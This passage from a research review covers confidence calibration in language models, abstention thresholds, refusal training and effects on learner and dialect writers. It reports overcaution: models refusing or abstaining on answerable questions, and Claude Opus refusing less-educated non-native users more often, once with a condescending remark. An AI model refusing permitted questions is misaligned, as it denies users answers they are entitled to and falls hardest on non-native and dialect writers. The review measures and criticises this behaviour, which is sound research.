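$$A \le A^*: \quad 0 \le \mathrm{ECE} \le 2(A^* - A) \qquad\qquad A > A^*: \quad 0 < \mathrm{ECE} \le 2(A - A^*)$$

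If the threshold is 60%, a model with 50% accuracy can have an ECE anywhere from zero to 0.20. A model with 70% accuracy has the same upper limit but can't reach zero.

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned four aligned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in two ways. The first method trained the models only to give the right answers. The second also trained them to predict the text of the questions, which raised accuracy further, and added a penalty for calibration error. The table shows averages over the four models.

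| Version | ECE, same sources as training | Accuracy, same sources | ECE, different source | Accuracy, different source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 0.174 | 57.8% | 0.118 | 68.1% |
| Trained on answers | 0.045 | 60.0% | 0.042 | 72.8% |
| Trained on questions and answers, with penalty | 0.083 | 77.9% | 0.075 | 72.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled questions improved both accuracy and calibration, which fits the claim that aligned models start in the calibratable regime. This version had no calibration penalty because adding one made little difference.

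The second version gained another 18 points of accuracy on familiar sources, but its ECE was nearly twice as high. It was no more accurate than the first version on the unfamiliar source, so the extra accuracy was specific to the training sources. Without the penalty, the second kind of training produced a model with 90% accuracy but poor calibration. Training on the penalty alone brought ECE close to zero but reduced accuracy to 25%, the level of random guessing among four options.

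A model could cross the threshold and still have an ECE of zero, at least when ECE covers only the confidence in the chosen answer. For example, a model that is right 78% of the time could report 78% confidence in every answer without changing the answers themselves. The non-calibratable regime is therefore better understood as describing what happens when fine-tuning pushes a model towards higher accuracy and its confidence rises too fast, rather than as a strict limit on what a model can do.

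### Calibration training on matched and mismatched data

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, trained the same four models with CALM, which flattens a model's output distribution by raising its entropy, while a constraint keeps the model fitted to the right answers. Because CALM does not use perturbed text, its results can help estimate how much calibration training alone harms performance.

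The researchers trained each model either on multiple-choice questions like those in their calibration test (matched data) or on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses (mismatched data). They measured general ability as average accuracy on five standard tests of common sense and science. The table shows changes from the original models in percentage points. The two variants of CALM also raise entropy, but one replaces the constraint with a fixed-weight penalty, and the other alternates between the two goals without linking them.

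| Method | Matched data, average | Mismatched data, average | Mismatched data, worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | +0.2 | −2.1 | −5.8 |
| Fixed entropy penalty | +0.9 | −3.2 | −8.4 |
| Alternating training | +0.2 | −21.3 | −34.4 |
| Label smoothing | −14.2 | −4.4 | −10.2 |

On matched data, all three entropy methods preserved general ability, but label smoothing lowered every model's score by about 14 points or more. On mismatched data, alternating training severely reduced general ability, while CALM's losses were mostly small.

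The same pattern appeared on the calibration test. After training on mismatched data, CALM cut average ECE from 0.171 to 0.078, but accuracy fell by an average of 2.8 points. Mistral-7B lost 8.2 points, a large loss to accept for better calibration. Alternating training left Mistral with an ECE of only 0.09 but 25.8% accuracy, so reporting calibration alone would have made a nearly useless model look successful.

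The calibration objectives may not have caused all of these losses. All four methods that fine-tuned Mistral on Alpaca lowered its accuracy on the calibration test by at least eight points, which suggests that the data or the fine-tuning settings caused part of the drop. A control trained on Alpaca with no calibration objective would show how large that part was, but Jin and colleagues did not include one.

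Different settings may also explain why the two studies disagree. Jin and colleagues tested Xiao and colleagues' method on matched data and found an ECE of about 0.24 for all four models, compared with 0.02 to 0.07 in the original paper. The studies share several authors, so a simple misunderstanding of the method is unlikely. Llama's accuracy was also higher in the later study, at 71.7% compared with 64.1%. The test questions differed, but heavier fine-tuning could have raised both accuracy and overconfidence.

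A developer who has matched data may not need to retrain the model. Temperature scaling reduced ECE to 0.02–0.06 on matched data, while CALM's ECE ranged from 0.04 to 0.25. On mismatched data, temperature scaling was unreliable and raised Llama's ECE from 0.18 to 0.25. The case for calibration training is therefore strongest when the model must handle text unlike the developer's labelled examples, but the entropy methods also lost more accuracy in that setting in these experiments.

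## How lower confidence turns into refusals of answerable questions

Underconfidence affects users when a system refuses to answer below a set confidence threshold. If the model's confidence on many answerable questions is just above that threshold, a drop of a few points makes the system refuse them. A model that stays confident on misspelled text causes the opposite problem, because the system lets its wrong answers reach users.

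Researchers have not yet measured how many refusals robust calibration training causes, so the evidence comes from experiments with confidence thresholds and from models trained to say "I don't know".

### Thresholds and coverage

A system with an abstention threshold τ answers when its confidence *C* is at least τ. Two figures describe the result:

$$\text{coverage} = P(C \ge \tau) \qquad\qquad \text{error rate among answers} = P(\text{wrong} \mid C \ge \tau)$$

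Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the error rate too. Brom and Weigang derive the best threshold for a calibrated model from the costs of a wrong action and a human review. If a wrong action costs as much as ten reviews, the threshold is 1 − 1/10, or 90%. At that confidence one answer in ten is wrong, so preventing one error takes ten reviews, which cost as much as the error itself. If the model is underconfident, and answers given at 88% confidence are right 95% of the time, the system still sends them to review and uses 20 reviews to prevent an error that costs as much as ten.

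Suppose 1,000 people type answerable questions with a few typos, and the model starts out calibrated. Robust training then lowers its confidence by four percentage points without changing any answer. The confidence threshold for answering stays at 90%.

| Questions | Right answers | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 291 | 97% | 93% |
| 400 | 372 | 93% | 89% |
| 200 | 176 | 88% | 84% |
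| 100 | 70 | 70% | 66% |

Coverage falls from 70% to 30% because the 400 questions in the second row now fall one point below the threshold. The system withholds 372 more right answers and 28 more wrong ones.

The coverage lost to a drop of size *d* is the share of inputs whose confidence was between the threshold τ and τ + *d*, so the average drop alone is a poor guide to it. Brom and Weigang's fine-tuned Laya had at least 97% confidence on 896 of 1,000 clean Portuguese requests. A four-point drop would leave all 896 above a 90% threshold, but with a 97% threshold the model would reject all 1,000 requests, because even 100% confidence would fall to 96%.

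A developer can correct for a uniform drop in confidence by lowering the threshold. In the table, lowering it from 90% to 86% restores every original decision. Methods that choose a threshold by counting correct answers in labelled data depend almost entirely on the order of the confidences, not their values. For the fine-tuned Laya, temperature scaling raised the number of accepted requests from 882 to 883 per 1,000.

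Resetting the confidence threshold does not help if training lowers confidence on noisy text more than accuracy warrants but leaves confidence on clean text unchanged. Correct answers to misspelled questions then rank below less reliable answers to clean questions, and a single threshold cannot accept the correct answers without also accepting the less reliable ones.

### Harmless refusals and blocked attacks

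Deliberate attacks may be much rarer than typos, so a small rise in refusals of harmlessly noisy text can outweigh a large gain in security. In a hypothetical example with assumed figures, 20,000 of 100,000 requests are answerable but contain harmless noise. Robust training raises the refusal rate from 5% to 10% on these requests, and from 30% to 80% on attacks that would otherwise produce a wrong answer.

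| Assumed share of attacks | Extra attacks blocked | Extra harmless refusals | Refusals per blocked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 1% | 500 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 1,000 | 0.4 |

Refusing twenty harmless requests may be acceptable if it stops a fraudulent bank transfer, but hardly if it stops a music player from choosing the wrong song. The problem would be hard to see in a test set with equal numbers of noisy and attacked inputs, where the model would block ten attacks for every harmless request it refused. The benefit may also be smaller than the table suggests, since an attacker whose request is refused can reword it and try again.

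### Thresholds that fail on noisy text

Keeping confidence high on noisy text also has a drawback. Brom and Weigang set thresholds on clean requests so that at least 95% of accepted answers would be right, then applied them to noisy requests. They repeated this with 1,000 samples of clean requests, using rules that allow for sampling error. They tested two models that pick from supplied options, the fine-tuned Laya and the commercial Jev.

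On clean text in both languages, the thresholds' accuracy guarantee held for both models. Under typing noise, it failed for Laya in 11 of 12 combinations of language and noise, and for Jev in 9 of 12. In the combinations where it failed, accuracy fell below 95% with 95% to 100% of Laya's thresholds, compared with 13% to 81% of Jev's.

The thresholds failed because their accuracy on clean text was only slightly above the target. The fine-tuned Laya was right on 97.3% of clean Portuguese requests, so a threshold could accept nearly all of them and still exceed the 95% target by about two points. A mixture of typos and other damage lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Jev's margin in English was 1.2 points, and the same noise lowered its accuracy by 1.3. On news headlines, typos lowered Jev's accuracy by only half a point, which could be chance, yet a fifth of its thresholds failed.

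In such cases the system needs to be less confident on noisy text. Brom and Weigang did not repeat the threshold test on the version of Laya they had trained with noise. That model answered 94.6% of noisy Portuguese requests correctly, so it too would have to withhold a few answers to reach 95% accuracy.

### Setting the threshold on mixed traffic

If the labelled examples contain the same mixture of clean and noisy text as the traffic, a threshold chosen with a margin for sampling error can keep its promise again. The price is that everybody gets the same threshold. Suppose half of the requests are clean and half noisy, and the model's confidence is spread in the same way over both:

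| Confidence | Share of requests | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% or more | 70% | 99% | 97% |
| 90% to 97% | 30% | 93% | 80% |

On clean text alone, a 90% confidence threshold accepts every answer, and 97.2% of them are correct. On the mixture, accuracy at that threshold is about 94.6%, so a developer who has promised 95% must raise the threshold to 97%. This raises accuracy to 98% but sends 30% of all requests to a person, including some clean ones, even though accuracy on clean text already met the target.

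Separate thresholds would let the system accept all clean requests and 70% of noisy ones, raising coverage to 85% if the two kinds are equally common. All the refusals would then go to people whose writing looks noisy. A guarantee of average accuracy across all requests can also hide poor results for these people. For example, if a fifth of requests are noisy and the system is right on 90% of those and 97% of clean ones, its average accuracy is 95.6%, which meets a 95% guarantee.

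Brom and Weigang used a stream of Portuguese requests in which the share with typing noise rose from none to all and back again every 2,000 requests. Resetting the threshold after every 500 requests kept accuracy among accepted answers above 95% in all but 0.7% of these 500-request periods. A method that only updated its estimate of accuracy at each level of confidence failed to do so in 51% of them.

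The successful method needed people to check 334 of every 1,000 requests, including a 5% spot check of accepted answers, so coverage was about 70%. The noise may explain only a small part of this checking, because the combined penalty for errors and reviews was 0.49 per request with noise and 0.44 for the same method without noise.

### What stricter rules cost

The rule for choosing a threshold can reduce coverage even on clean text. The simplest rule picks the lowest threshold at which the labelled sample reaches the target accuracy. That threshold only just meets the target in the sample, so it misses it on new data about half the time. Stricter rules require a margin for sampling error. One uses a lower bound on accuracy from a Beta distribution. Another, Learn then Test, starts at the highest threshold and works down until a statistical test fails.

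The table gives Brom and Weigang's results for a target of 99% on clean text. Each cell shows how many of 1,000 requests the model decided alone and, in brackets, the share of thresholds that missed the target.

| Model | Simplest rule | Beta lower bound | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Laya, Portuguese | 953 (41%) | 879 (2%) | 851 (2%) |
| Jev, Portuguese | 848 (39%) | 400 (1%) | 338 (1%) |
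| Laya without fine-tuning, English | 503 (53%) | 88 (3%) | 56 (1%) |

Stricter rules cut the weakest model's decisions by more than four fifths, the largest proportional drop of any model. They didn't reduce decisions where accuracy was comfortably above the target. With a target of 95%, the fine-tuned Laya decided 999 of 1,000 requests under all three rules. Stricter rules also need enough labelled data. Even if the sample contains no errors, the Beta rule needs at least 58 accepted examples to guarantee 95% accuracy and at least 298 to guarantee 99%.

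For the fine-tuned Laya at 99%, the Beta rule needed about 14 extra reviews for each error it prevented. That number rises as coverage falls. Withholding this model's least confident tenth of answers took about 5 reviews per error avoided, and withholding the next tenth took about 25. If robust training makes a model underconfident and nobody resets the threshold, the system withholds more answers and needs more reviews per error avoided, even though nobody has decided that the extra reviews are worth it.

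### Training models to abstain

Some developers directly train models to decline questions, without using a numerical threshold. The two training studies below concern this abstention training, so they are only indirect evidence about refusals after robust calibration training.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to recognise questions that lack necessary information or rest on a false premise. They first fine-tuned it on examples, then used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own responses and makes high-scoring ones more likely. On an answerable question, a right answer scored 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" −1. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" scored 0.3, plus another 0.7 if the model correctly explained what was missing.

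| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Trained with no penalty for wrong refusals | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Liang and colleagues compare the trained model with the original model, which is a poor baseline because it refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones. They conclude that the training preserves performance on answerable questions because accuracy rose by 8.4 points and refusals by only 1.6.

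Abstain-R1 compares much less favourably with the version trained without unanswerable questions, which is closer to a matched control. On answerable questions, Abstain-R1's refusal rate was 20 percentage points higher, its share of right answers was 10 points lower, and its share of wrong answers was about 10 points lower. It therefore lost roughly one right answer for each wrong one it avoided. It refused 68% of unanswerable questions, while the other version refused 4%.

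The penalty for wrong refusals matters because a model often can't tell whether a question is answerable. Suppose the chance that it is answerable is *a*, and the model would then get it right with probability *p*. If a justified refusal earns *r* and a mistaken one loses *k*, refusing earns more on average when

$$a < \frac{r}{r + p + k}$$

With *r* = 1 and *p* = 0.6, a model trained without the penalty scores best by refusing any question with less than a 62.5% chance of being answerable. A penalty of 1 lowers this threshold to about 38%. The confidence penalty that Hiremath and Hiremath propose for robust training has a similar gap.

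### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Abstention training can also go wrong when questions are mislabeled. Developers commonly ask the model each training question, keep the correct answer as the label if the model gets it right, and otherwise use "I don't know" as the label. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Purging the Gray Zone* that this mislabels many questions at the edge of what a model knows, because it treats lucky guesses as knowledge and known answers in the wrong format as ignorance. Similar questions then get opposite labels, and the trained model may refuse too much or keep making things up.

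Their remedy uses a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether the model's answer will be right. They used the probe's predictions as labels and trained only on the quarter of examples farthest from its decision boundary. The probe did little better than chance on the examples nearest the boundary.

Filtering improved the balance between answering and abstaining on ordinary questions, but it did not prevent over-abstention. The table shows results from a test in which every question came with a passage containing the answer. The probe read the model's state either at the end of the question or after an answer.

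| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.8% | 0% |
| Labels from the model's right and wrong answers | 61.0% | 11.8% | 27.2% |
| Probe on question, unfiltered | 67.3% | 13.0% | 19.7% |
| Probe on question, filtered | 51.5% | 9.2% | 39.3% |
| Probe on answer, unfiltered | 54.8% | 11.9% | 33.3% |
| Probe on answer, filtered | 55.8% | 9.2% | 35.0% |

All five methods reduced the number of right answers as well as wrong ones. With the probe on the question, filtering removed 3.8 points of wrong answers and 15.8 points of right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a missing one. With the probe on the answer, filtering improved both figures slightly.

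An and colleagues also varied the share of training questions labelled as known. A higher share produced more right answers and more wrong ones, and they conclude that abstention training can't eliminate both wrong answers and refusals of answerable questions. Typos could make the labelling harder, because they change some borderline answers from right to wrong. If a trainer labelled the misspelled question "I don't know", the model would learn to refuse a question it can answer when it is spelled correctly. The study did not test the effect of typos.

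### Offering "Unknown" as an answer

Models may abstain more simply because the prompt offers the option. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models logic problems whose right answer was always "true" or "false". When they added "Unknown" to the prompt as a third option, without any training, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. The same option had little effect on four-way multiple-choice questions.

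Ling and colleagues then removed the option to abstain and asked the models the questions they had declined to answer. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two options. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, a score of 66% means it knows about a third of the answers. The paper takes the score as evidence that the models could have answered the questions they declined, but many of these were questions they could not reliably solve.

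Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" produced almost as many abstentions. One model wrote that it would use the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". Models also abstained more often on problems that needed more steps. The extra option seems to have made them more likely to give up on hard problems, including some solvable ones. A developer comparing two models for over-abstention should therefore give both the same prompt and the same ways to decline.

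### Asking for clarification

A system that has low confidence on a misspelled question could reply "Did you mean the capital of Australia?" instead of refusing. The user can answer an unnecessary question with one short reply, but may leave after a mistaken refusal. The system still needs a way to determine when to ask for clarification.

Garg and Beck trained a detector on five language models of 1 to 32 billion parameters to estimate the risk that damage to a prompt will lead to a wrong answer. It uses the model's internal state after the first layer, before the model generates any text. Its mean AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success.

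Part of that score may come from detecting how badly a prompt was damaged, because the test pooled light and heavy corruption. Even so, predicting failure is much more useful than detecting noise. Another classifier distinguished damaged prompts from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00, but refusing every prompt it flagged would lose all the correct answers that models give to damaged prompts.

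When the failure detector flagged the riskiest 10% of prompts, 58% to 77% of them led to failures, depending on the model. It caught only 16% to 33% of all failures, so most mistakes would still have reached the user.

In this test, every model failed on at least a sixth of the prompts. Failures may be rarer in everyday traffic, and a larger share of the detector's flags would then be false alarms. On average, the detector found 2.6 times as many failures as random flagging. If it kept that advantage where only 5% of prompts fail, about 13% of its flags would be correct, and the other 87% would lead to unnecessary clarifying questions.

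That might still be acceptable, because the rule for setting thresholds also applies to clarifying questions. If having to answer one is a fiftieth as bad for a user as a wrong action, and the reply reliably settles what they meant, asking is worthwhile whenever calibrated confidence is below 98%. Garg and Beck proposed asking for clarification but did not test it with users. Abstain-R1 correctly explained what was missing in 81% of its refusals of unanswerable questions, but Liang and colleagues did not measure whether its explanations would help someone whose answerable question it had refused.

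## What this means for non-native writers and dialect speakers

Non-native writers and dialect speakers could be harmed most if a model learns to distrust irregular text. In most tests, models without robust training already give them slightly worse answers, though there is little evidence that their grammar alone triggers refusals. Nobody appears to have tested robust calibration training on authentic learner or dialect writing, so its effect on these groups can only be inferred. Related experiments suggest that teaching a model to read learner errors helps a good deal and barely reduces its accuracy on clean text.

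### How learner English differs from typos

Most learner errors are real words in the wrong form or place, whereas a random typo usually produces a non-word such as "austrailia". In *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, Yin, Long and colleagues (2020) studied about 59,800 sentences from essays by students in Singapore. About 6% of the words contain errors, and each faulty sentence comes with a correction, such as "after he grows up" for "after he growing up". The researchers wrote a program that inserts eight common kinds of error into clean text, involving articles, prepositions, linking words, singular and plural nouns, verb agreement, verb forms, word choice and word order.

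Learner writing can also differ in ways that no single word reveals. A standard scale for grading learners' essays has five dimensions: content, organisation, vocabulary, language use (mostly grammar) and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and layout). Random typos imitate only part of mechanics. Dialect features, by contrast, are not errors. For example, "She always studying" follows a regular rule of African American English that leaves out "is".

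A model trained to lower its confidence on random typos could therefore go wrong in two opposite ways. If it has learned to do so only on misspelled text, it will stay confident on correctly spelled learner text, even where a wrong preposition has led it to a wrong answer. It could instead have learned to lower its confidence on anything unlike edited English, including learner text whose meaning is clear. Pretrained models have the information needed for the second rule. Yin and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of BERT and RoBERTa, and at the best layers these separated correct sentences from ones with a learner error about 88% and 90% of the time. Nobody has checked which rule models learn from robust training.

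A model's confidence should drop only slightly on learners' writing. When the program inserted errors in the proportions found in the essays, 2% to 7% of BERT's and RoBERTa's correct answers on four language tasks became wrong. The program altered 13% to 15% of the words, more than twice the rate in the essays, so the models should make fewer mistakes on real learners' writing. When a search chose the most harmful errors, 20% to 34% of correct answers became wrong. A model whose confidence matched its accuracy on those worst cases would be far too cautious with an ordinary learner's writing.

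### What these writers already experience

Few studies use prompts that non-native speakers wrote themselves. For *Native Design Bias* (2024), Reusens, Borchert and colleagues collected more than 12,000 prompts from 124 native and non-native speakers and gave them to five models. On tasks with one right answer, the gaps between the two groups were about one percentage point at most. GPT-4o was right 94% of the time for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers.

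On the one subjective task, guessing the rating behind a food review, the gap reversed and grew. GPT-4o was right 77% of the time for native speakers and 84% for non-native speakers, partly because it read native speakers' reviews as more positive than they were. Everyone in the study had at least the English expected of a school leaver, and the researchers excluded prompts whose writers had misunderstood the task, so weaker writers may get worse results than these.

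Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, simulated a wider range of fluency. They took Chinese prompts that real users had sent to chatbots for writing tasks and had a language model translate them into English at set levels, from 1 to 4, on each of the five essay dimensions. At the lowest level, one prompt begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". The dataset, FABLE, has 190,911 prompt variants. The researchers gave 5,000 of them to 34 open-weight models, and another model graded the answers out of five.

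The answers rarely repeated misspellings and grammatical errors from the prompts, but their overall quality differed substantially. Each one-point improvement in a prompt's content, vocabulary, language use or mechanics was associated with an answer that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. Moving from the lowest to the highest level on the most influential dimension would therefore correspond to a gain of about 0.42 points, twice the gain of about 0.21 points from a model ten times larger.

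Zhou and colleagues conclude that surface mistakes matter less than vocabulary and the way a prompt develops its ideas. Their quality scores don't fit this conclusion well, because mechanics was one of the two dimensions with the largest effects. The other was content, and the model may not be the cause of the disadvantage there. A vague prompt leaves out part of what the user wants, so a careful human would also answer it less well. Human raters gave the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning, so the translations lost some detail.

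In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used grammar rules to rewrite test questions in six varieties of English. Singaporean English generally caused the largest losses. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 3.1, 1.6 and 2.8 points on the three sets of questions, so a calibrated model should lower its confidence by about that much.

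The paper's more dramatic figures count only questions that a model got right in standard American English. The small model Gemma-2B got 21.6% of those exam questions wrong when they were reworded in Singaporean English. Yet its overall accuracy stayed at 34.1%, because about as many wrong answers became right. Each question had four options, so a score of 34% means that the model was guessing much of the time, and rewording a question changes some of those guesses.

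A few grammar rules caused most of the accuracy loss. Pan and colleagues singled out "y'all", the omission of "is" or "are" before a noun phrase, and "it" used in place of "there". Where one of these rules applied, it accounted for at least 45% of the accuracy lost to the whole dialect. Testing with rule-based rewrites may understate the problem, since the paper cites work that found larger losses on African American English written by people than on text produced by the same rewriting software.

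Refusals seem to depend more on who the user claims to be. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question.

| Model | Refusals with no biography | Refusals for less educated non-native users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| Llama 3-8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |
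| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

Only Claude Opus, a model from 2024, refused these users more often. In one refusal, it wrote that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The questions were the same for every user, so the experiment tested the model's reaction to a described identity, not to noisy text.

Stating an identity and writing in a dialect can even have opposite effects. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the model Gemma 3 12B refused more often when users stated certain identities, including a Black identity. The increase for Black identity almost disappeared when the prompt used African American English instead, and Singaporean English also made refusals less likely. This is one model, but it is a good reason not to use the biography results to predict what happens to people who simply write differently.

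Newer models rarely refuse ordinary questions outright. *HealMed* (2026) counted explicit refusals in 3,600 answers per model to open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini-3-Flash never refused. The study did not test learner English, but if learner English has a similarly low baseline, even a one-percentage-point rise after robust training would stand out.

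### Whether irregular text makes models more cautious

Typos can make a model pick an answer when it should answer "none". In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models 3,822 passages, each about two people, and asked which person, if either, the passage linked to a stereotype. They then put typos into about 30% of the words. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer from "none" to one of the two people 240 times, and in the other direction only twice. For GPT-5.4 the counts were 30 and 24, a difference that chance could explain.

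Ryu and colleagues suggest that answering "none" requires weighing the whole passage, while a single legible fragment is enough to pick a name. Answering "none" is not quite the same as abstaining, because it is a judgment about the passage. But the result counts against the idea that noise naturally makes models hesitate. If a learner's message had the same effect, the system would act on a wrong answer instead of asking what the writer meant.

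Older models that had been taught to abstain seem to have behaved in the opposite way. In *It's Morphin' Time!*, Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) changed the endings of nouns, verbs and adjectives, which learners often get wrong. One question became "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" They tested BERT and SpanBERT, a related model, on finding answers in a passage. Some versions were trained only on answerable questions, while others had also learned to reply "no answer". The table gives F1 scores on the same answerable questions.

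| Model | Learned to reply "no answer"? | Clean | Random endings | Most harmful endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No | 93.1 | 90.9 | 82.8 |
| BERT | Yes | 81.2 | 74.1 | 57.5 |
| SpanBERT | No | 91.9 | 91.6 | 82.9 |
| SpanBERT | Yes | 88.5 | 84.9 | 69.5 |

Random word endings lowered the score of the BERT version that can abstain by 7.1 points, and that of the other version by 2.2. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias towards "no answer" when the grammar is unusual. They give an example but don't report how often this happened. They argue that allowing "no answer" leaves less room around each real answer, so a slight change in wording can make the model abstain. If they are right, robust training that also teaches abstention is riskier for language learners than training that only teaches the right answers.

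Stated confidence can also be too low for text that isn't in standard English. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate the difficulty of encyclopedia articles and state its confidence on a nine-point scale. It was right more often on French articles than on English ones (94.7% against 88.7%), yet its average confidence was lower (7.6 against 8.0). This mismatch arose without any robust training, though French is not learner English.

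### Why one threshold can treat groups unequally

A single abstention threshold can give one group both fewer answers and less reliable ones. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain this with the *margin*. For a model choosing between two options, with probability *p* on its choice, confidence on their scale is

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

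The margin is *c* if the answer is right and −*c* if it is wrong. With a threshold τ, the system gives a right answer when the margin is at least τ and a wrong one when it is −τ or less. It abstains in between. If *F*(*m*) is the share of a group's questions with a margin of at most *m*, accuracy among the answers is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

Suppose the margins for two groups of writers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 2 for people who write standard English and 1 for everyone else. A margin threshold of 1 corresponds to 88% confidence.

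| Group | Accuracy if the system always answers | Coverage with the threshold | Accuracy among answers | Right answers withheld per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 97.7% | 84.3% | 99.8% | 14 |
| Other writers | 84.1% | 52.3% | 95.6% | 34 |

The threshold makes both groups' answers more accurate, but the second group gets far fewer answers. Its error rate is 27 times the first group's, up from 7 times without the threshold. Jones and colleagues prove that when one group's curve is a shifted copy of the other's, as here, a threshold is never better for the weaker group than abstaining without regard to group, if both methods give the same total numbers of right and wrong answers. If the two groups are the same size, abstaining this way would give the second group 96.7% accuracy instead of 95.6%, and 64% coverage.

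The same pattern appeared in real data. In one test, BERT judged whether one sentence followed from another, with examples grouped by the correct answer and whether they contained words such as "not". When the model answered every question, accuracy was 65% in the worst group and 77% in the next worst. When it answered only half, accuracy rose to 75% and 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. In a set of photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more, because it was often most confident when it was wrong.

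None of these groups were dialect groups, but a similar problem appears across languages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) set a threshold for each of 25 models so that accepted answers in English would be 95% accurate. In other languages, accuracy at the same thresholds was 92.5%, because confidence had fallen only about half as much as accuracy. Using a separate threshold for each language restored 95% accuracy, but coverage was then 73% overall and 60% in Tamil, compared with 85% in English. Setting these thresholds also required labelled examples in every language. Separate thresholds would be harder to apply to learner English, because it has no clear boundary, whereas a developer can tell Tamil from English.

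Jones and colleagues had more success with training that minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. This made accuracy more equal across groups before any abstention, and abstaining then improved every group's results at similar rates. The method requires a group label for each training example, which developers often don't have. To narrow the accuracy gap for learners and dialect speakers, it may be more practical to train on the errors and grammar that cause it.

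### Training on learner errors

Yin and colleagues trained BERT on learner errors for the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They searched for the most harmful errors and added sentences containing them to the clean training data. Even a small number of these sentences raised accuracy on a corrupted test set from 46% to 82%, while accuracy on the original test set hardly changed. Ordinary learners would gain much less, because the 46% was measured on errors chosen to do the most harm.

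Tan and colleagues instead trained models on text with changed word endings. They counted the endings that had caused each model to make mistakes, then made four altered copies of each training example, choosing endings at random in the same proportions. The table shows the results after four passes through this data. To create the attacked text, they searched again for harmful endings after training. Translation scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

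| Task | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, all questions | 87.71 | 87.08 | 73.26 | 84.71 |
| SpanBERT, answerable questions | 88.52 | 86.15 | 69.47 | 82.92 |
| English–French translation | 43.16 | 40.60 | 20.57 | 30.82 |

Tan and colleagues describe this as robustness without a sacrifice on clean data. That is fair for the questions as a whole, but clean scores fell by 2.6 points on translation and 2.4 points on answerable questions. If the test had about as many answerable as unanswerable questions, the score on clean unanswerable questions must have risen by about a point. The model may therefore have become slightly more likely to reply "no answer" to clean text, even when the question has an answer. Tan and colleagues did not include a control trained for four extra passes over clean text, so the altered endings may not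 be the cause.

Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, did include such a control. They fine-tuned translation models either on clean European Parliament speeches or on the same speeches with one wrong article, preposition or noun number per sentence. The table gives two of their English–Spanish results in COMET, an automatic score designed to agree with human judgements of translation quality.

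| Model and error | Fine-tuning | Clean text | Text with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT, articles | None | 78.72 | 77.71 |
| | Clean text | 78.88 | 78.05 |
| | Text with errors | 78.94 | 78.89 |
| M2M100, prepositions | None | 75.99 | 74.63 |
| | Clean text | 77.14 | 76.14 |
| | Text with errors | 77.51 | 77.23 |

Training on errors closed most of the gap between clean and faulty text without worsening results on clean text. Those results were slightly better than the control's, but the difference is too small to treat as an improvement. The test used one error per sentence, which is mild, at least compared with beginners' writing.

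The same paper's findings suggest why this kind of training need not lower confidence. The models' early layers detected a wrong word, and later layers moved its numerical representation towards that of the correct word. After training on errors, traces of the mistake faded in the later layers. A model that corrects "these group" internally can translate it nearly as well as "this group", so there is little reason for its confidence to be lower. A loss that simply penalizes high confidence on irregular text does not help the model read it. The link to confidence is an inference, since Issam and colleagues measured only translation quality and internal states.

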